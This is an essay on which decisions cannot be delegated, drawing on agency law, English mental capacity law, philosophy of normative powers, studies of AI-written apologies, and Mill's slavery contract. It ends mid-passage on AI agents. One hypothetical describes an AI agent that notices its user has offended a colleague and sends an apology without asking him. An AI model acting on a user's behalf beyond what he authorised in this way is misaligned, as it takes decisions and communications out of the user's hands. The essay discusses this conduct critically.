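# Decisions that cannot be delegated: arguments from political theory, law and personal autonomy, and what they imply for AI agents

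## What it means to say that a decision cannot be delegated

A non-delegable decision is one that its holder may not, or cannot validly, hand to another party. In American law, according to the legal reference site USLegal, no agent can give testimony, make a will or vote for someone else. Political theorists and moral philosophers have proposed many more such decisions, including making laws, passing sentence and ordering a killing in war. People who defend these limits usually hold that the decision belongs to its holder even if someone else would make it just as well, and they need an argument for that claim.

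Most of the law on which decisions can be delegated concerns people who act for other people. The question has become pressing again because of AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions towards a goal on someone's behalf with little step-by-step instruction.

### Delegation, advice, execution and representation

A person delegates a decision by giving another party the power to make it, so that the result counts as the person's own or binds them. Suppose a woman authorises her lawyer to sell her house at whatever price he thinks fair. When he signs, she has sold it, even though she did not choose the price and may dislike it.

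A person who takes advice keeps the power to decide. If a lawyer only recommends a price, nothing happens until the client accepts it. But a client who signs whatever her lawyer gives her has in practice delegated the decision, even though she formally keeps the final say. The same thing happens on a larger scale in institutions through nominal review, where the rules require human approval but that approval does not determine the outcome.

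Execution means carrying out a choice that has already been made, rather than making it. According to All Daf's *Agency ("Shelichut")*, a guide to agency in Jewish law, anyone can obviously hire a worker to plough a field or paint a house, but it is more surprising that a person can hand over his ability to make decisions and enter into legal agreements.

Execution is hard to separate from decision because instructions have gaps. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not settled which platform to use, what to trade, which customers to pursue or how to pursue them. Whoever fills those gaps is making decisions, even though the user may feel that she has made the decision and left only the work. Human agents also receive incomplete instructions, which is why American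 agency law requires them to make reasonable inferences about what the principal wants.

Representation is broader than delegation. A guardian, for example, acts for a small child who never gave the guardian any power. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency in the strict sense as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees to do so. Company directors look after shareholders' interests but do not fit this definition. A complaint about poor representation is therefore not necessarily a complaint about delegation.

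### Unwise, void, wrong or impossible

"You can't hand that decision to someone else" can mean at least four things, and speakers often slide between them.

Saying that a decision cannot be delegated sometimes means only that delegating it would be unwise. For example, a retired teacher will probably lose money if he lets a nephew who knows little about shares pick his investments, but the problem would go away if the nephew knew more.

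Saying that a decision cannot be delegated sometimes means that the delegation would be legally void. A county elections supervisor in Florida asked whether a daughter with power of attorney could sign her mother's voter registration application. The mother could not write, but she was still eligible to vote because no court had declared her incompetent. Gleason (1998), in *Election law, voter registration application*, answered for the state's Attorney General that an agent may do whatever the principal could lawfully do, except for acts "so peculiarly personal" that nobody may delegate them. Gleason counted voting and registering among those acts unless a statute provided otherwise, so a registration signed by the daughter would be invalid however well she completed the form.

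A delegation can also be valid and still morally wrong. If a manager has a consultant choose which of her staff to dismiss, the dismissals may be legally effective, but the staff may still justly complain that she should have made the choice herself.

Finally, the speaker may mean that delegation is impossible because the act would be a different one if someone else performed it. If a son promises his father that he will think something over, he does not keep the promise by having his secretary think it over.

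Claims that a delegation is unwise, void, wrong or impossible need different evidence. Records of performance bear on whether it is wise. Statutes and rulings settle whether it is void, and legislatures can change the answer. Gleason, for example, contrasted Florida with Texas, where a statute had let certain family members apply to register one another. Neither kind of evidence shows that a delegation is wrong or impossible. Legal drafting can make a void delegation look like an impossible one. As the American Law Institute states the rule, a principal has not performed a non-delegable act if only her agent has carried it out. This is often a rule about legal consequences, which a legislature could change, even though it reads like a fact about the nature of the act.

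### The equal-quality question

Objections to delegation are often mixed with worries about mistakes. The equal-quality question, which separates the two, is whether an objection would remain if the delegate decided exactly as well as the person delegating. If it would not, the objection was about error, carelessness or disloyalty, and a better delegate would resolve it. An objection that remains is intrinsic, meaning that it concerns who decides and applies however good the delegate is.

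In *Eldridge v. Holway* (1857), the Illinois Supreme Court considered the rule that an agent may not pass his task to somebody else. It held that the rule applies only where a substitution might neglect or injure the principal's interest. The task was to deliver a written notice and swear to the delivery. Because this took no "confidence, skill, discretion or judgment", it made no difference who did it, and the rule did not apply. On this reasoning, the only objection to a substitute is that he might do the task less well.

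By contrast, the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Adams* that the Secretary of State had to consider a detention order personally. In July 1973 a junior minister at the Northern Ireland Office signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, who was then convicted of trying to escape. Decades later, Adams argued that the order had never been valid because the Secretary of State had not considered it personally. Both sides agreed that he had not. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) records that the only issue was whether he had to, so the quality of the junior minister's judgment did not matter. The judges unanimously quashed the convictions. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* contrasts the ruling with what had perhaps been the general understanding in government, that officials may act in a minister's place unless the statute clearly requires the minister's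 own decision. Policy Exchange, a think tank, argued that the judges had misread that doctrine, and published the text of an amendment meant to reverse the ruling's legal effects.

*Adams* also shows how easy it is to misapply the test. Adams relied partly on the gravity of the power to detain. A legislature might reserve a grave power to a senior minister because senior ministers can expect to answer for how they use it and so take more care. Such a rule would apply even when someone else would decide a particular case just as well, but the reason for it would still be that senior ministers generally decide better.

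The phrase "exactly as well" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the delegate would make the same choice every time, or that the delegate's choices would be equally good by some independent standard. A patient could accept a proxy who would pick the treatment she would have picked, but refuse one who would pick a different treatment with equal prospects. For a vote or a marriage, there may be no standard independent of the chooser's own will.

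The test also doesn't measure how strong an objection is. A worry about errors can justify a ban on delegation as long as no delegate is good enough, and an objection that passes the test may still be a bad one.

### Three families of argument

Most intrinsic objections belong to one of three families. The constitutive argument concerns the nature of the act:

1. Some acts are the acts they are only if a particular person performs them.
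2. This decision is such an act.
3. So a substitute who makes the decision, however well, has done something else.

For example, a neighbour who forgives a burglar on the victim's behalf has not given him the victim's forgiveness.

The authority argument concerns where the power came from:

1. The holder has the power to decide in trust from others.
2. Someone who has a power in trust may pass it on only with the permission of those who gave it.
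3. They have not given that permission.
4. So the holder has no right to pass it on.

For example, a treasurer whom the members of a club elected may not make her brother treasurer, even if he is better with money.

The owed-decision argument starts from the person at the receiving end:

1. The decision affects someone who has a claim that a particular kind of decider make it.
2. The delegate is not a decider of that kind.
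3. So delegating the decision wrongs that person, even if the outcome is the same.

For example, a defendant with a right to a jury has a grievance if a panel of professors convicts him, even if any jury would have convicted him too.

The families of argument differ in whose permission would remove the objection to delegating. If the constitutive argument is sound, nobody's would, because permission cannot turn one act into another. Under the authority argument, those who granted the power can allow its holder to pass it on, so disputes are often about what they allowed. Under the owed-decision argument, the natural person to ask is the one with the claim, though holders may be unable to waive some claims.

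Prohibitions on delegation also differ in whom they cover. A general bar prohibits delegating to anyone, human or machine. German law on wills provides an example. According to the English text in LawEuro's *Division 3. Will*, a testator must make a will in person and may not leave it to another person to specify who receives a gift or what the gift is. The bar covers the choice itself as well as the signing of the document, and it applies to a trusted sister as much as to a computer program. A machine-only bar prohibits delegating to machines but allows delegating to other people. For example, a hospital might let a consultant pass a decision to any qualified colleague but never to software.

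Defenders of a general bar on delegation have to explain what is special about the holder of the decision. A bar only on delegating to machines allows other people to stand in, so its defenders must identify something those people have and machines lack, or offer evidence about errors.

### The law's starting point

The law ordinarily presumes that people may delegate. Section 2304 of the *California Code, Civil Code* (published by FindLaw) allows a principal to authorise an agent to do anything the principal might do, except acts that require the principal's personal attention. The Montana Legislature's *What acts agent may perform* has nearly the same wording and traces the rule to 1895. An act within the agent's authority then counts as the principal's, with its bad consequences as well as its good ones. Dalley writes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets people act through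 agents and also ensures that they do not escape liability by doing so.

Neither statute lists the acts that need personal attention. Lawyers have decided this case by case, and their answers vary from place to place. An older American textbook, Chest of Books' *Appointment Of Agent For Illegal Purposes*, treats some acts as "inherently personal" on grounds of public policy. These include official duties for which a particular person was chosen, which is the authority argument in brief. The English Mental Capacity Act has its own list of decisions that nobody may make for a person who lacks capacity. In Jewish law, by contrast, All Daf counts the marriage ceremony among the things an agent can carry out.

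Agents face a further limit, the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"), though the principal can lift it. According to the American Law Institute, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt writes that an agent can typically appoint a subagent if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents, or if an emergency calls for action to protect the principal and the two cannot communicate. In California, Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349* allows delegation in four cases: the act is "purely mechanical", the agent cannot lawfully do it and the subagent can, local usage allows it, or the principal has specially authorised it. The exception for mechanical acts writes the distinction between execution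 and decision into statute. Limits on a legislature's power to hand over law-making raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

### AI agents

The word "agent" has two meanings. Reynolds (2018) derives it from the Latin *agere*, to act, but observes that the noun normally refers to a person who acts for another. Computer scientists often use it for anything that acts. AI agents fit both senses in ordinary speech, since they act and do so for a user.

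Kolt contrasts AI agents with language models that produce text on request and leave the user to act on it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break agency down into seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representing its surroundings and its own state, pursuing goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning and monitoring itself, learning from results, and doing all this more or less without outside control. Even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some of these capacities. People still mostly set the goals for current AI agents, and the agents work out the steps.

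How much a person delegates depends on how she states the goal. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination and leaves the driving to the car, including split-second choices. Most people would call that execution. In Kolt's example of an overseas holiday, the agent researches destinations, judges which one best suits the traveller's tastes and budget, and then books the flights and arranges the visa. "Arrange me a holiday" is as short an instruction as "take me to the station", but it leaves the choice of destination to the agent, and the traveller may not notice that she has delegated it.

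Some AI agents also delegate tasks to other agents. AutoGPT, an early and not very reliable one, could create subagents to help with its tasks. Kolt asks when an AI agent should have authority to do this, and whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human user. Agency law has a default answer to the question of authority, but scholars dispute whether it applies to AI agents at all. According to an official comment to the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. Kolt takes this to be the apparent consensus, though he cites scholars on both sides. He suggests that the two sides might be reconciled by treating agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying agency law as systems become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman,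 another legal scholar he quotes, doubts that this would help, because a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its authority, and the hardest cases will involve systems that have gone beyond their users' control.

If an AI agent is legally only an instrument, a person who uses one acts in person, as she does when she writes with a pen, and the rule about personal acts may not prohibit it. But someone writing with a pen still chooses the words, whereas someone who tells an AI agent to decide for her has given away the power to decide, even if the law treats the agent as an instrument.

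## Marriage, sexual consent and voting: acts English law lets no proxy decide

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out who may decide for people in England and Wales who cannot decide for themselves, for instance because of dementia or a severe learning disability. A carer can make decisions about daily care, an attorney can sell a house, and a specialist court, the Court of Protection, can decide a question itself or appoint a deputy to do so. Whoever decides must act in the person's best interests. But the Act excludes some decisions from this scheme.

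### The excluded decisions

Section 27 excludes:

- consent to marriage or a civil partnership
- consent to sexual relations
- consent to a divorce, or to the dissolution of a civil partnership, on the basis of two years' separation
- consent to a child's placement for adoption, or to an adoption order
- parental responsibilities that do not concern the child's property
- consents under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Acts of 1990 and 2008, which regulate fertility treatment

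Section 29 adds voting in an election for public office or in a referendum.

Both sections open with the words "Nothing in this Act permits", so the Act gives proxies no authority to make these decisions. The best-interests test does not apply, because it governs only decisions that the Act allows someone to make. Suppose a man with advanced dementia has lived with the same woman for thirty years. Even if marriage would secure her a pension and everyone who knows him agrees that he would have wanted it, the Court of Protection cannot consent to the marriage for him.

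An attorney cannot consent either. An attorney under the Act is someone the person chose while she still had capacity, so the exclusions also rule out true delegation in advance.

The law firm Anthony Gold, in *Do you need mental capacity to vote?*, says some of the decisions are excluded because they are too personal and the rest because other legislation governs them. Adoption is an example of the second kind. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, when a birth parent lacks the capacity to consent, the rules in adoption law on dispensing with consent apply. The adoption may therefore go ahead, but the parent is not treated as having agreed to it. The exclusion for parental responsibilities also seems to be a practical arrangement, because regulations on special educational needs have restricted it since 2014. The entries on separation have lost most of their importance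 because divorce law in England and Wales dropped separation as a ground in 2022.

Marriage, sex and voting are the decisions on the list that best fit the description "too personal". They are also the ones where an objection to proxies is most likely to hold even if the proxy would decide as well as the person.

### Making the choice and carrying it out

A British voter who will be away on polling day can appoint a proxy. She tells the proxy which candidate she wants, and he marks the ballot paper at the polling station. Section 29 does not affect this arrangement, because the voter has made the decision and the proxy only carries it out. But nobody may choose for a voter who lacks capacity. Anthony Gold adds that no doctor should assess anyone's capacity to vote, because the Act does not apply to voting rights. So a woman with dementia may vote even if her reasons are muddled, and her son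 may not decide her vote, however well he knows her politics.

The law cannot easily enforce the distinction between casting someone's vote and choosing it for them. The ballot is secret, so nobody can check whether a proxy followed the voter's instructions or received any. A voter with mental capacity can therefore delegate the choice undetected by telling her proxy to pick whomever he likes.

Marriage by proxy follows the same pattern. Montana lets a person who cannot attend her wedding authorise someone in writing to stand in, but the officiant must be satisfied that she has consented. English weddings require both parties to be present, yet English courts have recognised proxy weddings held abroad. In *Apt v Apt* (1948), the Court of Appeal upheld a marriage celebrated in Buenos Aires while the bride was in London. The judges distinguished the method of giving consent, which was a matter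 for Argentine law, from the fact of consent. Sixty years later, in *KC v City of Westminster*, the same court considered the marriage of a man with autism and a severe learning disability, whose family had married him by telephone to a woman in Bangladesh. The marriage was valid under Bangladeshi law, but the court refused to recognise it because he could not consent to marry and nobody could consent for him.

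Wills do not fit the pattern, because the Court of Protection may make a will for an adult who lacks capacity, and in doing so it chooses who inherits. Under German law, as the previous section described, even a capable testator cannot delegate that choice. English law also treats wills as unusually personal, since it lets only the court, not a deputy, exercise this power. But the court can still choose for the person, so the personal nature of a decision cannot fully explain sections 27 and 29.

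A more likely explanation is that property has to go to somebody when its owner dies. If she leaves no will, the intestacy rules determine her heirs, and a judge who knows her circumstances may choose better ones. Medical treatment is similar, since withholding it also has consequences for the patient. By contrast, nobody has to marry or vote. The law can leave those decisions unmade, though this is a real loss for someone like the man with dementia and his partner.

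### The constitutive argument in full

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that some utterances perform acts rather than describe them. A bride who says "I do" at the right point in the ceremony is getting married. Such utterances, which Austin called performative, work only if there is an accepted procedure and the right person carries it out in the right circumstances. Otherwise the act misfires, meaning it does not happen. If a passer-by smashes a bottle against a ship and announces a name, the ship still has no name. Austin separated misfires from abuses, in which the act happens but is hollow. Someone who promises to repay a loan while intending to keep the money has still made a promise.

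The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described promising and consenting as uses of a normative power, which is the ability to change what people may or must do by acting with the intention of changing it. On his account, people have these powers because it is valuable for them to be able to make such changes at will.

Together these ideas give a fuller version of the constitutive argument:

1. Marrying, consenting to sex and voting change what other people may or must do.
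2. They have this effect because they express the person's own choice.
3. When a proxy chooses, the result expresses the proxy's choice, or at best his estimate of hers.
4. So the proxy's act lacks the feature that gives the original its effect. It misfires, however well he chose.

The argument explains why even an accurate prediction cannot replace a person's own decision. If a husband correctly predicts that his wife would agree to sex, he has learned something about her, but she has not agreed. Similarly, if an AI system could predict every citizen's vote, the citizens would still not have voted. Proposals for AI agents that deliberate on citizens' behalf raise further questions.

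The argument's weak point is the step from the second premise to the third. A woman who authorises her lawyer to sell her house has also made a choice, to let him choose, and the law treats the sale as hers. A sales manager can promise delivery by Friday and bind the company. A homeowner can let her housekeeper decide which visitors to admit. So people can delegate many promises and acts of consent, though philosophers often use both to illustrate the argument. Anyone defending it has to explain why authorising someone else is enough to sell a house but not to marry.

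Raz's account suggests looking at the purpose of each power. People can sell property so that they can manage their affairs as they like, and a lawyer can help them do that. The power to consent to sex gives a person control over her own body at the time, and giving someone else standing authority to consent for her would remove that control. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 accordingly defines consent as agreement "by choice", made with the freedom and capacity to make that choice. This explanation seems right, and it makes sexual consent the strongest case for the argument.

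Voting is a weaker example of a decision that by its nature cannot be delegated. One good reason to stop citizens from handing over their votes is that some would sell them and others would collect them, which would destroy political equality. That reason concerns how delegation affects everyone else and has little to do with the nature of voting.

Marriage is an even weaker example of a decision that cannot be delegated, because some legal systems have let an agent choose the spouse. The Talmud considers a man who tells an agent to betroth a woman to him without saying which one. If the agent dies before reporting back, the man may not marry any woman who might be a close relative of his unknown bride. The rule makes sense only if the agent's choice would have bound him. Someone who thinks marriage cannot be delegated can reply that it now means a union that two people choose for themselves.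 They may be right, but their argument then depends on a view about what kind of marriage a society should have, and they need to give reasons for that view.

Even where the constitutive argument succeeds, it shows only that a substitute has done something different, not that anyone has acted wrongly. If the passer-by had named the ship as a joke, nobody would have had much to complain about. Showing that someone acted wrongly takes a further premise, which varies from case to case. Sex without consent is a grave wrong because one person acts on a permission that the other never gave. When a son fills in his mother's ballot paper, a vote she did not cast is counted, and other voters can complain about that. Someone who gets his brother to apologise to a friend for him still owes the friend an apology.

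### Apologies, vows and the use of a ghost-writer

Apologies also show that it can be hard to tell which part of an act has to be one's own. If a man's brother takes his phone and sends "I'm sorry" to a friend, the man has not apologised. If he decides to apologise, asks his brother for help with the wording, reads the draft, means it and sends it, he has. In an archived magazine article, *Here Comes the Bride, With AI-Generated Wedding Vows*, the philosopher Quinn White similarly argues that a person makes vows his own by saying them and need not have written them. English civil weddings support this view, since statute prescribes the words by which the couple marry and personal vows are optional.

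Many people nevertheless dislike the idea of a spouse or friend letting AI write such things. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six pre-registered studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used tools such as ChatGPT for various tasks. Participants thought somewhat worse of AI users in general. The effect was strongest for what the researchers call socio-relational tasks, such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and much weaker for writing code or planning a schedule. Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy, even when those people were open about it and gave good reasons. Collins reports in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that this held even when the writing was of high quality.

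*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the equal-quality question directly. Its two studies had 399 participants in total. In the first, with 119 people, a friend called John sent a message after a neighbourhood event had gone badly, either apologising or blaming the participant. GPT-4 had written all the messages, but only some participants saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of the text, so any difference between the groups came from the label.

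Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate as John did. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 8 and 2 would give 0.8, strong evidence of warmth, while 0.5 would mean the message was not evidence either way. Without the label, an apology was stronger evidence that John was warm, and blame was stronger evidence that he was cold. In the second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and blame.

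This suggests that participants mainly saw AI help as weakening the evidence about what the sender was like. An apology is easy to fake, and *Sorries seem to have the harder words* cites research in which people found apologies more sincere when they came with compensation. Effort over the wording may also make an apology seem more sincere. If so, people object partly because AI help makes it harder to tell whether the sender is sorry, and a friend who already knew that John was sorry would have less reason to mind the label. But the results also fit the idea that the message was less fully John's own act, which would make both his warmth and his coldness harder to see in it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

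How much AI help people tolerate is also uncertain. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, summarise an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which participants found AI-assisted apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive. The effect was smaller when the sender had used AI only to translate or correct grammar, which fits the distinction between choosing and execution. But one participant in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) doubted the sincerity of any apology letter written with AI, "even just a little".

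Zhu and Molnar's own experiment shows how far the penalty depends on disclosure. They gave 647 Americans an email in one of four scenarios. Some participants learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had generated it, some that it could be either, and some heard nothing about AI. If people allowed for the possibility of AI, their impression of the sender should be a weighted average:

*I*<sub>U</sub> = *p*<sub>H</sub>*I*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>AI</sub>*I*<sub>AI</sub>

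Here *I*<sub>H</sub> and *I*<sub>AI</sub> are the impressions of a sender known to have written the message or to have used AI, and the *p* terms are the probabilities of each. Someone who thought the two equally likely should form an impression halfway between them. Participants who knew about the AI judged the sender much more harshly. Those who heard nothing about AI judged him almost exactly as if he had written every word, although 46% of the sample had used such tools for messages in the previous two weeks. Even when reminded that AI might have been involved, participants judged him too favourably by this standard. A sender who wants to be liked therefore has a reason not to disclose that he used AI.

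Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, tested whether people judge a friend who gets help from another person as harshly as one who uses AI. They asked 208 people about a fictional close friend who gave support, gave advice or marked a birthday, either unaided, with AI or with another person's help. The two kinds of help did not differ significantly in their effects on perceived effort, satisfaction with the friendship, uncertainty about it or appropriateness. ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend* reports that the human helper belonged to an online writing community, and quotes Liu's conclusion that people object to any third party. However, the sample was small for a claim that both kinds of help have the same effect. With about 70 people per group, the study would have missed a difference of a third of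 a standard deviation about half the time.

*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which people imagined sending heartfelt messages they had not written. They felt as guilty about a message secretly written by a friend as about one written by AI, but felt no guilt about a printed greeting card. The researchers attribute the guilt to dishonesty, which a card avoids because everyone knows the sender did not write the verse. But dishonesty cannot fully explain how other people react, because Claessens and colleagues found a penalty even for users who admitted using AI.

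For personal messages, the evidence so far favours a general objection to outsourcing and gives little support to a bar on machines alone. The pattern may be different at work. In experiments that Reif (2024) presented on a poster, participants judged employees who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than employees who got help from other sources.

Reactions like these are good evidence that people expect friends and partners to write their own apologies, and that expectation matters morally. A man misleads his friend if he knows she will assume he wrote the letter himself and lets her do so. But expectations change, and if people came to see AI-drafted letters as they now see printed cards, this objection would no longer apply.

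The ratings also concern character, and people can think badly of someone without thinking that he had no right to act. Many people would think a man cold for sending his mother a one-line birthday text, but few would say that he was not allowed to. The ratings also do not directly support the constitutive argument. Someone who calls an apology insincere still accepts that it was an apology. In Austin's terms, an insincere apology is an abuse rather than a misfire.

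In most of these scenarios, too, the sender has decided to write and the AI supplies the words. But an AI agent with access to its user's messages could notice that he had offended a colleague, judge that an apology was due and send one without asking him. However well written the message was, the user would not have apologised, because he would not know that he had done anything wrong.

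## Handing over one's whole life: Mill's slavery contract and the all-purpose AI assistant

The rules on marriage, sex and voting each concern one kind of decision. But a person might also delegate so many ordinary decisions that she no longer runs her own life, even though nobody would object to her delegating any one of them. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through an extreme case, a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery.

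### Mill, Locke and Rousseau on selling oneself

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended the principle that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good. One might expect him to let a man sell himself. Instead, Mill approved of laws that make such a sale void, and argued roughly as follows:

1. We leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty.
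2. A voluntary choice is also evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable, or at least bearable.
3. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act.
4. Afterwards, the fact that he remains a slave is no evidence that he wants to be one, because he cannot leave.
5. So the reasons for respecting voluntary choices do not support this one.

Mill thought these reasons applied well beyond slavery, though he accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to give up some freedom.

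John Locke had reached the same conclusion in his *Second Treatise* (1690), in a passage that Ellerman (2024) quotes. Locke wrote that a man has no power over his own life, so he cannot give that power to someone else by agreement. This is an authority argument, because Locke believed that human lives belong to God, and it has little force for people who do not share his theology. It also applies only to absolute slavery, in which the master may kill the slave. Locke allowed people to sell themselves into what he called drudgery.

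Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a man who renounces his liberty renounces his humanity, because actions have no moral character unless the will behind them is free. He also thought a slavery contract was empty, because the master would own everything the slave had, including any claim the slave might bring against him, and so would owe nothing in return.

### Can Mill forbid the contract?

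The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery, because he thought people can generally waive their rights. A man who gives away his house also gives up his freedom to use it, and nobody thinks this makes the gift void.

Mill also faces objections from people who share his dislike of paternalism, or interfering with someone for his own good. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defended Mill's ban on paternalism as absolute. But suppose a well-informed man sells himself into slavery to pay for his daughter's operation. If the ban is absolute, the law cannot void the sale for his sake, and Arneson concluded that Mill could not consistently make an exception for slavery.

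Joel Feinberg similarly thought that criminal law could stop people from harming themselves only when their choice was not substantially voluntary, as *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains. He suggested that a state might still refuse to enforce slavery contracts because it could rarely be sure that the seller had chosen freely. This reason depends on the risk of mistakes, so a perfect test of voluntariness would remove it. Gerald Dworkin, whom Sneddon quotes, accepted some paternalism. He thought the main reason to forbid the contract was to preserve the person's liberty to make future choices.

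C. L. Ten offers Mill a better defence in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*. Suppose that after a few years the slave hates his life and refuses to work, and the master asks a court to make him. The court can refuse without being paternalistic, because enforcing the contract would help one person harm another who now objects. Ten's argument would still let a man serve a master all his life, provided he kept choosing to. Ten would even enforce a "slavery" contract that came up for frequent renewal and limited what the master could demand without the slave's current consent.

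This defence succeeds because it concerns what other people may hold someone to, rather than what he may give up. It also applies easily to AI. If a woman lets an AI assistant manage all her affairs for thirty years, the law has no reason to stop her. But if she signs a contract giving the company that runs the assistant irrevocable control of her affairs, a court should not enforce the contract.

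### Responsibility for one's own conduct

Arthur Kuflik argued in *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984) that people cannot give up their autonomy, or self-government, because they remain responsible for what they do. A soldier who has promised to obey every order must still judge whether he may carry out an order to shoot prisoners, and his promise will not excuse him if he shoots them.

Ellerman's *Inalienable Rights* makes a similar point by comparing people with tools. Someone who lends a shovel can let the borrower decide how to use it, and the borrower is then responsible for the results. A man who hires himself out cannot transfer responsibility, because he is still the one who acts.

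This argument works well against a promise of total obedience but less well against using an AI assistant, because the user does not promise to obey it. She has it act for her, and agency law already lets people delegate while holding them liable. Because they remain responsible, they have a reason to supervise.

Kuflik reached a similar conclusion about machines in *Computers in control* (1999). In Kuflik's view, people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, whether human or computer, but cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must be ready to check from time to time that the expert is doing what they authorised, and to withdraw its authority if it isn't.

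Kuflik also thought that people should do some things themselves even if a computer would be more reliable, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving the daily crossword. The crossword is easier to explain, since a completed grid is no use to someone who wanted to solve it. He believed that a meaningful life requires people to use their own faculties and respond to others, so there is a limit, which he did not specify, to how much of it anyone or anything else can live for them.

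### Raz's independence condition

Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers a way to find it. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, had argued that accepting authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, and Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets his argument against Raz's. Raz replied that authority can be a service, because it can help people to do what they already have reason to do. As Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out the theory, an authority is legitimate only if it meets three conditions:

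- **Normal justification:** the person would conform better to the reasons that apply to her by following the authority than by not doing so.
- **Independence:** on the matter in question, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself.
- **Dependence:** the authority's directives come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to her.

A doctor who prescribes a dose of antibiotics will usually meet all three conditions. A matchmaker who picks husbands wisely may meet only the first and last, because most women would want to choose a husband themselves even if they chose less well. Raz explains this by arguing that people partly create their own lives through the projects and relationships they choose. On the equal-quality question, the independence condition therefore implies that a person should decide some matters for herself even if the delegate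 would decide better.

Whether the condition is met also varies from person to person. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the rule to the board, but the condition may not be met for a member to whom the decision is an important exercise of autonomy. Similarly, a man who sees food only as fuel can let an AI assistant plan all his meals, while a keen cook who did the same might lose something she values.

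Raz was writing about commands that create duties, which an assistant does not issue. But he compared following an authority with taking advice or using a technical device, and said that in each case people keep their "ultimate self-reliance" because they use their own judgement to decide what to rely on. Kirby argues that this is true only if legitimate authority requires the person to believe reliably that its conditions are met, and that other parts of Raz's work suggest it does not. An AI user who has no idea whether her assistant invests her savings sensibly is not relying on her own judgement, even if it invests them very well.

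Placani adds that people may be unable to compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it themselves. A father might accept that an assistant would choose a slightly better school for his son, but not know how much better the school would have to be before he should let the assistant choose. Raz's condition identifies the two values he has to weigh but provides no way to compare them.

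### Deferring on moral questions

Moral questions are a good test because many people who happily rely on experts for medicine or tax feel uneasy relying on them about right and wrong. Suppose a nurse asks an AI assistant whether to report a colleague who has been drinking at work. It correctly advises her to report him, and she does so only because it told her to.

Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that someone in this position lacks moral understanding. The nurse may know that she should report her colleague, but she does not understand why, so she could not explain it to him or work out what to do if the facts were slightly different. Hills thinks acting well includes acting for the reasons that make the action right.

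Sarah McGrath treats the unease as a puzzle. If there are moral facts and some people know them better than others, why should relying on those people seem stranger than relying on a weather forecaster? Part of her answer is that anyone can check a forecast against the weather, but we have to use our own moral judgement to assess a moral adviser's record. This difficulty would disappear if we somehow knew that the adviser was reliable, but Hills's objection would remain.

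David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that people who refuse to defer may be risking other people's interests. If the nurse knows an adviser is more reliable than she is but follows her own view, she increases the risk of wronging her colleague or his patients. Enoch accepts that moral understanding is valuable, but he does not think others should bear this risk so that she can exercise it.

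Enoch's defence of deferring seems right for a single urgent decision that affects other people, but it is weaker as a defence of deferring every time. Someone who never works through moral questions herself will probably get worse at moral reasoning, which she needs in order to tell whether an adviser is any good.

### Fifty choices a week

In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), Mateescu argues that the problem with delegating to AI agents lies in repeated delegation rather than in isolated acts. He is especially concerned with "background delegation", in which systems keep acting for a user who pays them little attention. He contrasts this with Calendar.help, an earlier service that arranged meetings by email. Its users delegated a narrow task and could easily see and correct what it did.

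Suppose Ruth makes fifty choices a week, such as when to visit her father, whether to move her savings, which invitations to accept and which articles to read before an election. An assistant could make each choice exactly as well as she does and save her ten minutes each time.

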